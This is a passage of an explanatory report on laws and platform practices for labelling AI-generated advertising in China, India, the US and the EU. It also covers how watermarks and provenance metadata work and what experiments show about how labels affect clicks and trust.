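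Anyone who posts AI-made content on a Chinese platform, including an agency, must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Platforms must check files for the hidden label and add their own notice. If the hidden label is missing but the uploader has declared the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-made. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-made. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label.

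An exception allows a provider to supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it, which is useful to advertisers, who often want clean footage to edit. The user agreement must first make clear who must label the content, and the provider must keep records of the request for at least six months. The agency would still have to declare that the video is AI-generated when posting it.

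Applying the Chinese rules takes much less judgment than applying the American laws, because nobody has to decide whether a performer is prominent or a perception is false. The Chinese labels are also less useful to viewers for telling important uses of AI from trivial ones, since an accurate picture of a jar and an invented doctor can carry much the same notice.

### India

On 10 February 2026, India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries, which are services such as social networks that carry other people's content. The changes took effect ten days later. The amended rules are law, unlike the guidelines of the Advertising Standards Council of India, and an advertisement in India may have to satisfy both.

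The amended rules apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, pictures or video that a computer has created or altered so that they seem real, and that show a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for a real one. The rules exclude routine editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, if it doesn't materially change the meaning of the original. The definition covers the presenter and the dermatologist's cloned voice. It probably doesn't cover a picture of the jar alone, since a jar is neither a person nor an event, but the advertising council's guidelines cover misleading product pictures.

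India's draft rules of October 2025 required a visible label covering at least 10% of the display, or a spoken one during the first 10% of a recording, which would be three seconds of a thirty-second radio advertisement. Technology companies objected, and the final rules dropped the percentages. Visible labels must now be easy to notice and perceive, and audio disclosures must come before the content. The tool's operator must also embed permanent identifying data in the file where this is technically feasible.

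A fixed percentage is easier to check than "prominent" because it can be measured. But 10% is too much for some formats and can be too little for others, since a large pale strip may be easier to overlook than a small, bold caption. The final wording leaves more to judgment and will probably lead to more disputes over faint labels.

These duties fall mainly on intermediaries, including those that offer tools for making synthetic content. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders to declare whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label any content that is. The face-cream company or its agency would make the declaration.

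### The presenter under each law

The table assumes that the presenter only states facts about the cream that the company can prove.

| Law | Does it cover her? | What label? | Who must add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, since 9 June 2026 | Yes | Any conspicuous statement that a synthetic performer appears | The cosmetics company, if it knows she is synthetic; the agency's duty is unclear |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, because she delivers the message | Words close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" | Whoever creates the advertisement and causes its publication |
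| Pennsylvania, from 21 December 2026 | Probably not | None for her; the altered close-up would need the statutory wording | The advertiser |
| China, since 1 September 2025 | Yes | A visible label on the opening frame and near the player, and hidden data in the file | The AI tool's provider; the agency declares the content, and the platform adds a notice |
| India, since 20 February 2026 | Yes | A prominent visible label, and embedded data where feasible | The AI tool's operator; a large platform also labels what the uploader declares |

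### Can American states compel a label?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by businesses. Advertisers argue that compulsory AI labels burden their speech because the labels take up space, suggest that something is wrong with the advertisement, and apply even when every claim in it is true. The strength of this argument depends largely on which of two tests a court applies.

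The stricter test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electricity company. Misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. To restrict any other advertising for a lawful product, the state needs a substantial interest, and its rule must directly advance that interest without restricting more speech than necessary.

The more lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985). A lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services. Under this test, a disclosure rule stands if it is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

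California wrote its law with *Zauderer* in mind. The legislature declared the label a "purely factual commercial disclosure" that is necessary to prevent deceptive advertising. The law states that it doesn't regulate an advertisement's content beyond requiring the label. These statements don't bind a court, but they show how the state would defend the law.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An analysis by the California Legislature lists labour and consumer technology groups as supporters, and the Motion Picture Association and industry groups as opponents of an early version. That version covered any use of a synthetic performer in an advertisement. The legislature later limited the bill to prominent synthetic performers, which makes the law easier to defend because it now applies mainly where viewers are likely to treat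 the performer as a speaker.

Supporters reply to the advertisers that the label corrects a false belief the advertiser created. Some support for this reasoning comes from outside the labour movement. *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach to artificial intelligence advertising*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the bill applies existing false advertising standards to one kind of omission, the failure to reveal that a seemingly human performer isn't real, and doesn't redefine deception.

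Advertisers who oppose labelling laws have a good precedent in New York. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The court held that consumer curiosity, which Vermont had relied on, doesn't by itself justify compelling even a true statement. An advertiser could argue that using an AI-generated presenter, like using the hormone, is a production method that doesn't change the product.

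The comparison is weaker than it looks because people who bought the milk knew that it was milk, whereas many viewers of the face-cream video would wrongly believe that a human being was speaking to them. *Colgate-Palmolive*, the case about the fake sandpaper, also helps the states, since the Supreme Court accepted that an advertiser can deceive people about what they are seeing even when its claim about the product is true. But that case concerned a picture offered as proof of the claim. New York's law also covers a generated man who crosses the background for two seconds, and the state could offer little justification for that beyond viewers' curiosity.

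The outcome of a close case could depend on evidence. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a notice that California required from unlicensed pregnancy centres, even assuming the lenient test applied. The state had shown only a hypothetical harm, and the notice could drown out a centre's own message. A state defending an AI label would therefore need to show that viewers mistake synthetic performers for people and that this matters to them. It would also help to separate that harm from the threat to actors' jobs, because SAG-AFTRA's members compete with synthetic performers for work, so opponents could question whether the law is really meant to protect consumers.

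A label's size also affects whether American courts will allow it. In 2019 the federal appeals court for California blocked a San Francisco rule that required health warnings to fill 20% of some advertisements for sugary drinks, partly because the evidence suggested that a smaller warning would work. India's abandoned 10% rule might have had trouble in an American court. Neither New York nor California sets a minimum size, and it would be hard to argue that a short line of text drowns out a video.

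Pennsylvania's law is the easiest of the three to defend if read narrowly, because misleading advertising has no constitutional protection. However, that reading makes the law nearly redundant. A broad reading would give consumers more information, but the state would have to justify requiring labels on accurate images, such as a picture of a sandwich.

### The federal government and state AI laws

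On the day Hochul signed New York's law, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with a national policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, but Congress can, and so can a federal agency using powers Congress has given it. The order therefore told federal bodies to look for other ways to achieve this, and gave the FTC 90 days to explain how its ban on deceptive practices could override state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

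The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, well after that deadline. It is a proposal. The FTC took comments until 31 July, and Ferguson said they would help it write the final version. Even a final version would be guidance and not a rule, as the law firm Steptoe points out, so it would show how the FTC intends to use its powers but wouldn't bind a court.

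The FTC argues that people expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. Federal law, in the agency's view, then overrides the state law to the extent that the two conflict. Its example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it accuses of coercing companies into altering outputs for ideological reasons. Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the executive order had singled out the same law, which Colorado has since revised.

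The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the FTC can't override state AI laws that Congress hasn't displaced, and that the statement would make the agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also argues that the proposed disclaimers would make the First Amendment problem worse. Objections to compelled disclosure can therefore be raised against the federal government as well as the states.

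The proposed statement doesn't appear to cover labelling laws. The FTC (2026) describes it as applying to companies that market AI systems, and the face-cream company doesn't market one. More importantly, a label doesn't make an AI model's output less truthful. The advertising agency can generate the presenter it wants, add the words "AI-generated person", and obey both New York's law and the FTC Act. A conflict would require something like a state law that forced a tool to misdescribe its output, and none of the three state laws does that.

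The executive order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel AI developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that would violate the First Amendment, and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An agency that generates a presenter could count as a deployer, so the government could conceivably target a labelling law. But the order covers only disclosure rules that are already unconstitutional, so the government would have to win the same argument about *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* that the advertisers would. In the meantime, the order doesn't excuse the face-cream company from adding a label in New York.

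## How marks and labels travel from the AI tool to the viewer

A labelling law works only if the people who know how an agency made an advertisement pass that knowledge on. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) divides the process into four steps: the AI tool embeds a mark in the file, the advertiser or its agency declares that it used AI, the platform checks the file, and the platform displays a label. China and India regulate all four. The EU's AI Act regulates the first and makes the agency responsible for the label, but it leaves declaration and checking largely to the platforms. A later section covers the platforms' duties under other laws.

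### The tool embeds a mark

The main standard for signed metadata, known to consumers as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft, Google and the BBC. When an AI tool finishes the face-cream video, it writes a short record into the file, which can include the tool's name, the time and a code meaning that a trained model generated the content. The tool then computes a hash, a short number that depends on the whole video and changes if even one pixel does. It adds the hash to the record and signs the record with the tool maker's secret cryptographic key.

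Checking software recomputes the hash from the video and compares it with the one in the record. It also confirms that the signature matches the maker's public key and that the maker is on a list of trusted signers. If someone alters the video but keeps the old record, the hashes differ and the check fails. Editing software that supports the standard avoids this by adding its own signed record, which refers to the earlier one.

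The signature guarantees that nobody has changed the record since the maker signed it, but not that the record is true, and it doesn't prevent anyone from removing it. The record is stored beside the picture data, so a program that copies only the picture produces a file that looks just like one that never had a record.

A pixel watermark, by contrast, is part of the picture. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and another to recognise those changes. Google trains the two networks together so that the pattern survives ordinary editing.

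A much cruder watermark shows why tiny changes are enough. Suppose a tool follows a secret random pattern to make half the pixels in a million-pixel image one step brighter on a 256-step scale and the other half one step darker. Viewers won't notice the change. A detector that knows the pattern adds up the brightness of the first half and subtracts the brightness of the second. In an unmarked image, the halves nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by about 50 steps, the result will usually be within about 50,000 of zero. In the marked image, every pixel adds one step to the difference, so the result is about a million, or 20 times the chance variation. Cropping the image to a tenth of its pixels reduces the result to about 100,000 and the chance variation to about 16,000. The signal is still clear, as long as the detector can work out which part of the pattern remains.

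A watermark holds much less information than metadata. It may also disappear if another AI model redraws the picture, because the pixels are new even though the content stays the same.

| What happens to the file | Signed metadata | Pixel watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The agency edits it in software that supports C2PA | Survives, with a new signed record | Usually survives |
| The agency exports it from software that doesn't | Disappears or fails the check | Usually survives |
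| The platform compresses it and drops the metadata | Disappears | Usually survives |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Disappears | Usually survives |
| Someone films the screen with a phone | Disappears | Sometimes survives |
| Another AI model redraws it | Disappears unless the second tool copies the record across | Often disappears |

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission treats marking and detection as inseparable, so a provider that embeds a watermark but gives nobody the means to read it breaks the rule. Picture and sound each need a mark, so the cloned voice in the face-cream video must carry its own.

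Tools don't have to mark standard editing or changes that don't substantially alter the input. The Commission's examples of exempt edits include colour correction and red-eye removal, whereas replacing a face or synthesising a particular person's speech requires a mark. This test is hard to apply to the altered close-up, because a tool that smooths lines can't distinguish a holiday portrait from an advertisement for wrinkle cream, so a cautious provider will mark both.

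The European Commission's Code of Practice is based on the view that no single technique currently meets all four requirements. Providers that sign it must normally use at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must design the combination to withstand compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, format changes and filming of a screen, and test it against deliberate attacks. The Code calls for low error rates but gives no number, and providers may test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. These are targets, and some marked files may not meet them.

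Plain text can't carry metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone, made by slightly biasing the model's choice of words. It exempts very short text and calls for a watermark above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The five-star review under the face-cream video is probably too short to carry any mark.

Signatories must also ban customers from deliberately stripping the metadata, keep any metadata they recognise in files that customers upload for further editing, and refuse to sell tools for removing marks. The Code encourages them to offer a button that adds a visible label when the customer exports a file. This button may help a small agency more than any watermark, because the agency can add the label while someone still remembers that the presenter isn't real.

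Generators on the market before 2 August 2026 had a grace period until 2 December. If the agency made its presenter in October with a tool that went on sale in 2025, the file may lawfully have no mark, even though the agency already had to label it. Every generator on the EU market now has to mark what it produces, but the UK has no equivalent duty, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Article 50(2) binds only providers, and the Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve the marks they receive.

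### The advertiser declares the use of AI

Unmarked files will circulate for a long time, so platforms also ask advertisers whether their content is synthetic. In July 2026 Google began adding an AI label setting to five of its advertising products, including Google Ads and Merchant Center. Google's documentation for Display & Video 360, its tool for larger advertisers, describes the setting as optional. An advertiser can attest that a picture or video is synthetic or that it isn't, or leave the field blank, which produces no label. Once an advertiser has answered, it can change its answer but can't return the field to blank.

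The same documentation describes the negative answer in two ways. In one place the answer confirms that the content doesn't need a label, and in another it means that nobody created or edited the content with AI. These descriptions lead to different answers for a real car shown in front of an AI-generated coast road, which needs no label in the EU. An agency that follows the first would answer "not synthetic". Under the second that answer is untrue, so an agency that follows it will end up with a label in the EU that the law doesn't require.

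Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) warns that using the setting doesn't guarantee compliance with any particular law. Advertisers may instead put a label in the picture themselves. Google has exempted these labels from its policies against text overlays and watermarks, which an agency might otherwise have breached by obeying New York's law. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that Google doesn't require a label on every AI-made advertisement but follows the rules of places that require one. Google is stricter about election advertising, where advertisers must disclose synthetic content that matters to the claims.

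According to *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide by the marketing company Billo, TikTok accepts AI-made content in advertisements only if the advertiser uses TikTok's label or adds their own disclaimer, and it rejects or restricts advertisements where it finds undisclosed AI. As written, this is the strongest of the three platforms' rules, but enforcing it depends on TikTok detecting the undisclosed content.

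Meta gives advertisers a checkbox to disclose media they created or edited with AI. Jon Loomer complains in *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More*, written for people who buy Meta advertising, that ticking the box means only that a label "may" appear. Meta also tells advertisers that it labels AI content automatically, which leaves them unsure when to tick the box. A face-cream company that relied on automatic labelling could easily end up with no label in New York, where the company itself is responsible for the disclosure.

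### The platform checks the file

A platform can check a file by reading its marks or by analysing the picture for traces of AI. Rijo reports that in May 2024 TikTok became the first video platform to read Content Credentials and automatically label imported material. Meta has labelled advertisements made with its own AI tools since 2024, and on 1 June 2026 it began looking for signals from other companies' tools. Because Meta relies on "industry-standard signals", it may find none in a video that an agency assembled in software that drops metadata, even if the agency did not intend to hide anything.

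Even an intact mark is useful only to a platform that can read it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes a March 2026 audit by Indicator, a publication about online deception. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta had marked them using the IPTC's own metadata property, so the other platforms probably didn't look for it or had dropped it on upload. The audit covered ordinary posts, and advertisements may pass through different systems.

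Labelling can also fail within a single company. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta set up to review its content decisions, was concerned by reports that Meta applies the C2PA standard inconsistently even to its own tools' output. The Board found that labelling of video depended on users disclosing AI use or staff escalating a case, and considered this inadequate for the volume of AI content.

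The Code of Practice is meant to make it easier to read marks from different AI providers. Signatories must offer free detection tools, although smaller providers may charge heavy users, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common way to query one another's detectors, a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use, or a shared detection service. Until then, a platform that wants to check for every watermark has to run or query each provider's detector separately.

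Software that looks for traces of AI doesn't need a mark, so it is the only option once every mark is gone. The Code's drafters judged this forensic detection too immature to meet the Act's requirements and left it optional. The main danger is that a platform will reject an honest advertiser's genuine photograph because a detector wrongly flagged it. Large platforms check so many files that even a small error rate produces many such cases.

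### The platform shows a label

In *Expanding AI transparency in ads*, Sharma (2026) announced Google's "How this ad was made" panel on 9 July. Viewers can open it from the three-dot menu or information icon on ads in Search, YouTube and Discover. Google fills in the panel automatically when an advertiser uses Google's AI tools, and otherwise relies on the advertiser's declaration.

The panel appears only for advertisements with AI-made or AI-edited parts, according to Google's *AI Transparency in ads*. If it is missing, either nobody used AI or nobody declared it. Viewers have to look for the panel, so it couldn't satisfy the EU's rule on clear and distinguishable labels or New York's rule on conspicuous ones. Google therefore also places a visible label on declared advertisements in the EU, India and New York. Its documentation doesn't yet list California, whose law takes effect on 1 January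 and requires particular wording.

A label can also be lost between the company that sells the advertisement and the website that shows it. Google's *AI labeling regulations* (2026) tells website owners that labels may appear on advertisements bought through Google's own tools, but that the systems Google provides for selling their space have no labelling features. An advertisement bought through another company's tool therefore needs a label from somewhere else, and the safest place to put it is in the image itself.

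Meta has made its AI label less visible. *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025) set out rules that put an "AI info" label next to the word "Sponsored" on ads containing a photorealistic person generated with Meta's tools. Labels for less striking edits could go in the three-dot menu. Since June 2026 the label has appeared in a new "About this ad" screen in that menu, and Meta promises only that it will "sometimes" appear next to "Sponsored" as well. Pavón presents the change as giving people one central place to look, and notes that the arrangement may differ where the law requires. Few viewers can react to a label that they have to open a menu to find.

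In May 2024 Meta began putting "Made with AI" on posts whose files contained signals of AI use. Some of those posts were real photographs that photographers had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Meta now explains that a photo editor can leave such a signal even when it uses AI only to change an image's size or colour. The label therefore implied that AI had made pictures it had only edited. Photographers complained, and on 1 July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

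The new wording is no longer false, but it tells viewers less because it covers both a photograph with a speck of dust removed and an image of a woman who never existed. A better solution is for the mark to record what the AI did, as the Code of Practice encourages providers to do, so that the platform can label generated and edited content differently.

### An audit of advertising on Facebook and Instagram

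The October 2026 audit that found only two disclosures among 3,379 AI-flagged advertising files also checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none. According to Rijo, Resemble AI, which ran the audit, searched Meta's public Ad Library in September for the names of 509 companies in 26 industries and collected 15,433 advertisements, which yielded 37,768 image and video files. Its own detector flagged 8.9% of the files, and it looked for disclosure by checking whether the advertising copy mentioned AI. Resemble sells detection software, so it gains if the problem looks large, and its report ends by advertising its products.

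The sample includes more than brands' own advertising, because a search for a company's name also turns up retailers, affiliates and scam pages that use the name as bait. Resemble therefore sorted the files by who ran them. It couldn't recover where most of the advertisements had appeared, so nobody can tell from this audit how many of them broke the law in New York or the EU.

The detector's error rates matter a great deal for the headline share of 8.9%. A detector flags some of the real AI files and wrongly flags some genuine ones, so:

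flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Sensitivity is the proportion of AI files that the detector catches. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The rates in the following table are assumptions chosen to show the effect, not measurements of Resemble's detector. Both rows assume it catches 90% of AI files.

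| Assumed share of genuine files wrongly flagged | Implied true share of AI files | Genuine files among the 3,379 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 7.9% | about 700 |
| 5% | about 4.6% | about 1,800 |

If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine files, more than half of the files it flagged would be genuine, because genuine files vastly outnumber AI-generated ones. A platform therefore shouldn't reject an advertisement based on a detector's result alone.

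Resemble argues that its rates are minimums because it scanned only the visuals in its main collection. In a smaller set of betting and cryptocurrency advertisements, where it also scanned the sound, it detected 62 of 142 fakes from the audio alone. A visual scan would miss a cloned voice like the one in the face-cream video. But false alarms inflate the reported rates while missed voices lower them, and without published error rates for this kind of material, it is unclear which effect is larger.

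The finding about disclosure holds up much better. Even if 1,800 of the flagged files were genuine, at most two of the remaining 1,600 or so would have had copy that mentioned AI. But a count of advertising copy misses labels inside the picture or in Meta's menu. Also, about 30% of the fakes that Resemble categorised weren't photoreal, and many of those would need no label under any of the Western rules.

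The missing metadata is harder to interpret. The IAB had been asking members since January to attach C2PA metadata to AI-made material, but in September older AI tools were still within the EU's grace period, so some files may never have had a mark. Others may have lost theirs in an agency's editing software or when Meta processed the upload. A metadata check would also have missed a watermark such as SynthID. Someone could narrow this down with little effort by uploading advertisements with known marks, downloading them again from the Ad Library and counting the marks that remain.

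## What AI labels do to consumers and to advertisers' results

If the agency labels its presenter "AI-generated person" and the platform keeps the label visible, the cosmetics company will want to know how much business it will lose as a result. The 31.5% fall in clicks that the IAB cites comes from one research project, and people who repeat the figure often don't say what was compared.

### Where the 31.5% comes from

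Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose, Vilma Todri and Panagiotis Adamopoulos, of New York University and Emory University, compared advertising pictures that human experts designed, human designs that AI modified, and pictures that AI generated from scratch (NYU Stern, *The AI Advertising Paradox*, 2025). They tested the pictures in a laboratory and also ran them as paid advertisements on the Google Display Network, which places banners on websites and in apps.

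The field campaign advertised beauty products. It had ten versions, 105,999 impressions (single showings of an advertisement) and 4,026 clicks, according to *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by Dataïads, a company that sells AI advertising software. Unlabelled human-made advertisements had a click rate of 3.73%, and unlabelled advertisements that AI had generated from scratch had a rate of 4.44%. The researchers estimated a rate of 2.56% for advertisements with wording such as "AI-generated".

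The fall from 3.73% to 2.56% is the well-known 31.5% drop in clicks, allowing for rounding. The baseline is therefore an unlabelled advertisement made by people, as The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* confirms. Mobilocard's *48% of ad buyers think viewers reject AI creative* (2026) wrongly describes the drop as the effect of adding a label to the same AI-made advertisements.

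The right baseline depends on the decision. For a company choosing between a photographer and a labelled AI picture, the relevant figure is 31.5%. For a company that already has an AI picture and is considering the effect of a label, the relevant change is from 4.44% without the label to 2.56% with it, a fall of 42%. The 42% is rough because the estimate for labelled advertisements seems to cover AI-modified designs as well as fully generated ones. On either baseline, the label more than cancelled the 19% gain from using AI.

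The drop is too large to be due to chance. If the ten versions shared the impressions equally, each had about 10,600, and a click rate near 3.7% would typically vary by about 0.2 percentage points by chance. In the laboratory, people also rated identical pictures lower when they knew that AI had made them.

It is harder to say how far the result applies elsewhere. The abstract, reproduced in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), gives the loss as "up to 31.5%", so other estimates in the paper may be smaller. Google's software also helps decide who sees each advertisement, so the labelled versions may have reached somewhat different people. The campaign's click rates were also unusually high. *AI in disguise* reports 116 million clicks from more than 16 billion impressions on another display advertising platform, a rate of about 0.7%. The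 campaign's audience clicked five times as often and may not react to a label as most audiences do.

### Experiments that found less harm, or none

According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a June 2026 paper by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice in the *Journal of Business Research* covers eight studies, including data from Meta, and also found that disclosing AI reduced clicks, lowering click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. This figure is in percentage points, so it can't be compared directly with NYU's 31.5%. A loss of 2.23 points would be a 60% fall from a click rate of 3.73%, but a 22% fall from a rate of 10%. Patil and Rice attribute the loss to perceived effort, because people who learned that AI had made an advertisement thought the company hadn't tried very hard, and suspected that the product was poor too.

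The advertising research company MediaScience got a more comfortable result for advertisers. It showed a video advertisement to 900 Americans in five groups, one without a label and four with different labels. Marketing Dive reports these results:

| Label in the video | Realised that AI made it | Liked the advertisement | Positive about the brand | Recalled the brand unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
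| None | 36% | 63% | 51% | 54% |
| Text, first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% | 60% |
| Text, seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% | 61% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% | 61% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% | 54% |

MediaScience found no significant decline on six measures, including which brand people chose, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers*. But the study could easily have missed a real five-point loss in brand attitude. Five equal groups would have about 180 people each, and at that size a difference between two groups has to be roughly ten points to be statistically significant. The seven-point gain in liking with text labels and the seven-point loss with the icon could therefore both be due to chance. MediaScience also ran the study with MediaPet, its own AI video platform, so it benefits if labels turn out to be harmless.

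Academic researchers have found no harm either. *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments, with 326, 269, 342 and 238 people, on how much an advertiser should explain about its use of AI. Only the second experiment had a group that saw no disclosure. Participants rated an advertisement for an invented backpack brand on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.33 with no disclosure, 4.34 with a statement that only acknowledged AI, and 4.44 with one that explained what AI had done at each stage. With about 90 people in each group, these differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

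Le and colleagues nevertheless argue that clear disclosure helps, because people who found the statement clearer also found the process that made the advertisement more credible, and liked the advertisement more. They may be right, but people who like an advertisement may well rate everything connected with it more generously, including the disclosure, and an analysis of ratings can't easily separate the two explanations. In the fourth experiment, people said whether they would click on a fried-chicken advertisement if they saw it on Facebook. Saying so commits them to nothing, so their answers are weaker evidence than the 4,026 real clicks.

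Experiments with text suggest that people can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults read an article, and half of them saw an AI label on it. The label made the article seem less accurate but had little other effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a public policy. They were told that an AI had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about its author. The argument shifted people's views by about the same amount in each case. The researchers chose policies that few people had strong opinions about, so the participants were in a fairly similar position to someone reading about a new face cream.

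### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement may come down to whether people took in the label. In the MediaScience test, 64% of those who saw no label failed to realise that AI had made the video, compared with 51% of those who saw text on the screen throughout. If the groups were otherwise alike, the label informed only about one in five of the people who would otherwise have missed this, so it couldn't have lowered the average score much. Le and colleagues made people read the statement before they saw the advertisement, so inattention can't explain why the scores in their second experiment barely moved.

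The effect of disclosure also depends on the product. Patil and Rice found that it did more damage to advertisements for handmade goods and less to those that stressed the efficiency of machines. Le and colleagues review earlier experiments in which AI involvement hurt luxury brands, and others in which disclosing it did the most harm in advertisements about something intangible, such as the person providing a service. In the cases where AI did more harm, the buyer is partly paying for human effort or human company.

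Shampoo and face cream fit that pattern less neatly, but a label might hurt their advertisements for another reason. Viewers take glossy hair in a shampoo advertisement as evidence that the product works, and an "AI-generated" label gives them reason to disregard it. A picture of a backpack is weaker evidence to begin with, so a label matters less. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, some of the lost clicks in the NYU study came from people sensibly discounting what the images showed.

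A label's wording also affects the result. Three students at Linnaeus University in Sweden interviewed people aged 18 to 30 about AI-made video advertisements, MediaCat reports. The interviewees trusted "created with AI assistance and human supervision" more than "fully AI-generated", which they thought sounded cheap and lazy. A handful of interviews can't measure an effect, though they can suggest reasons for it. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in three laboratory experiments. The more automation a label implied, the more it damaged people's attitudes and their sense that the advertisement was authentic, and the damage was greater if they saw the label before the advertisement. This may be partly because people read too much into the label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked distrust of AI-labelled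 headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work.

An advertiser could use these findings to explain its use of AI more clearly or to obscure it with softer wording. "Created with AI assistance and human supervision" is true of the face-cream video, since the agency's staff wrote the prompts and chose the presenter, but viewers couldn't tell from it that she doesn't exist. California's model wording, "no human performer is depicted", is much more informative, but it is at the end of the scale that hurts advertisers' results most. Le and colleagues found that a detailed disclosure did more for credibility when a badge stated that the advertisement's use of AI had been assessed for compliance with the EU AI Act. The badge was a mock-up, and a company that copied it without any assessment would be deceiving people.

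Labels can also warn of a risk instead of describing how content was made. Wittenberg and colleagues (also covered in *Unspectacular Feed*) compared labels that explain how a post was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds made people believe misleading posts less, but the plain AI label hardly changed whether people intended to engage with them. A warning label on a fake testimonial would have to say "no customer had this experience". No advertiser would volunteer that, which is a good reason not to publish the testimonial.

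There is less evidence about labels on AI-generated people, which are the face-cream company's main concern. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) reports that 817 American adults rated AI-generated headshots as higher in quality than professional photographs of the same people, but that disclosure lowered the rating. Le and colleagues also cite experiments with charity appeals, in which people felt less empathy and were less willing to donate when they knew the faces were AI-generated. Both results suggest that labeling the presenter would make the company's video less effective. But a headshot doesn't try to sell anything, and a charity appeal depends on pity, so neither result shows how large the effect would be. The company could measure it by running the video with and without the label in a place where the law doesn't require one.

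### How labels make unlabelled content look genuine

Labelling some content can also make unlabelled content seem more credible. This implied-truth effect can arise whenever only part of the AI content is labelled.

The more advertisers comply with labelling, the more safely viewers can assume that an unlabelled advertisement was not made with AI. Suppose 30 of every 100 advertisements are AI-made. If 80% of those are labelled, 6 of the 76 unlabelled advertisements are AI-made, so a viewer who assumes that an unlabelled one is not will be wrong about 8% of the time. If only 10% are labelled, 27 of the 97 unlabelled advertisements are AI-made, and the viewer will be wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 30% if there were no labels. People used to seeing labels may not take compliance into account. Even when 80% are labelled, the six unlabelled AI advertisements are likely to include those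 from the advertisers with most to hide.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the largest test, two survey experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When the researchers labelled only some of the AI-generated images, the unlabelled images seemed more authentic. The labels also made people less likely to believe and share posts with AI images, even when the claim in the post was true.

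CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, found much the same in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of how people use AI labels. The labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, but people relied on them too heavily. They became more willing to believe false claims that came with ordinary photographs, and more doubtful of true claims that came with labelled AI images. Explaining the labelling rules may not prevent this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research on credibility warnings in which unlabelled posts still gained credibility after participants had learned how the labelling worked.

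These experiments used news, and viewers are probably already warier of advertisements. If the effect carries over to advertisements, it helps swindlers who leave their deepfakes unlabelled. It also helps those who use fakes made without AI, such as a retouched "after" photograph, because these wouldn't need an AI label.

How much a label hurts an advertiser's results may also depend on whether people think they are seeing a mixture of AI-made and human-made content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles written by humans and said that AI had written some of them. This lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. If it holds for advertising, the penalty could shrink as AI-made advertisements become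 normal, and the 31.5% from 2025 would be a poor guide to 2030.

### Whether people can tell without a label

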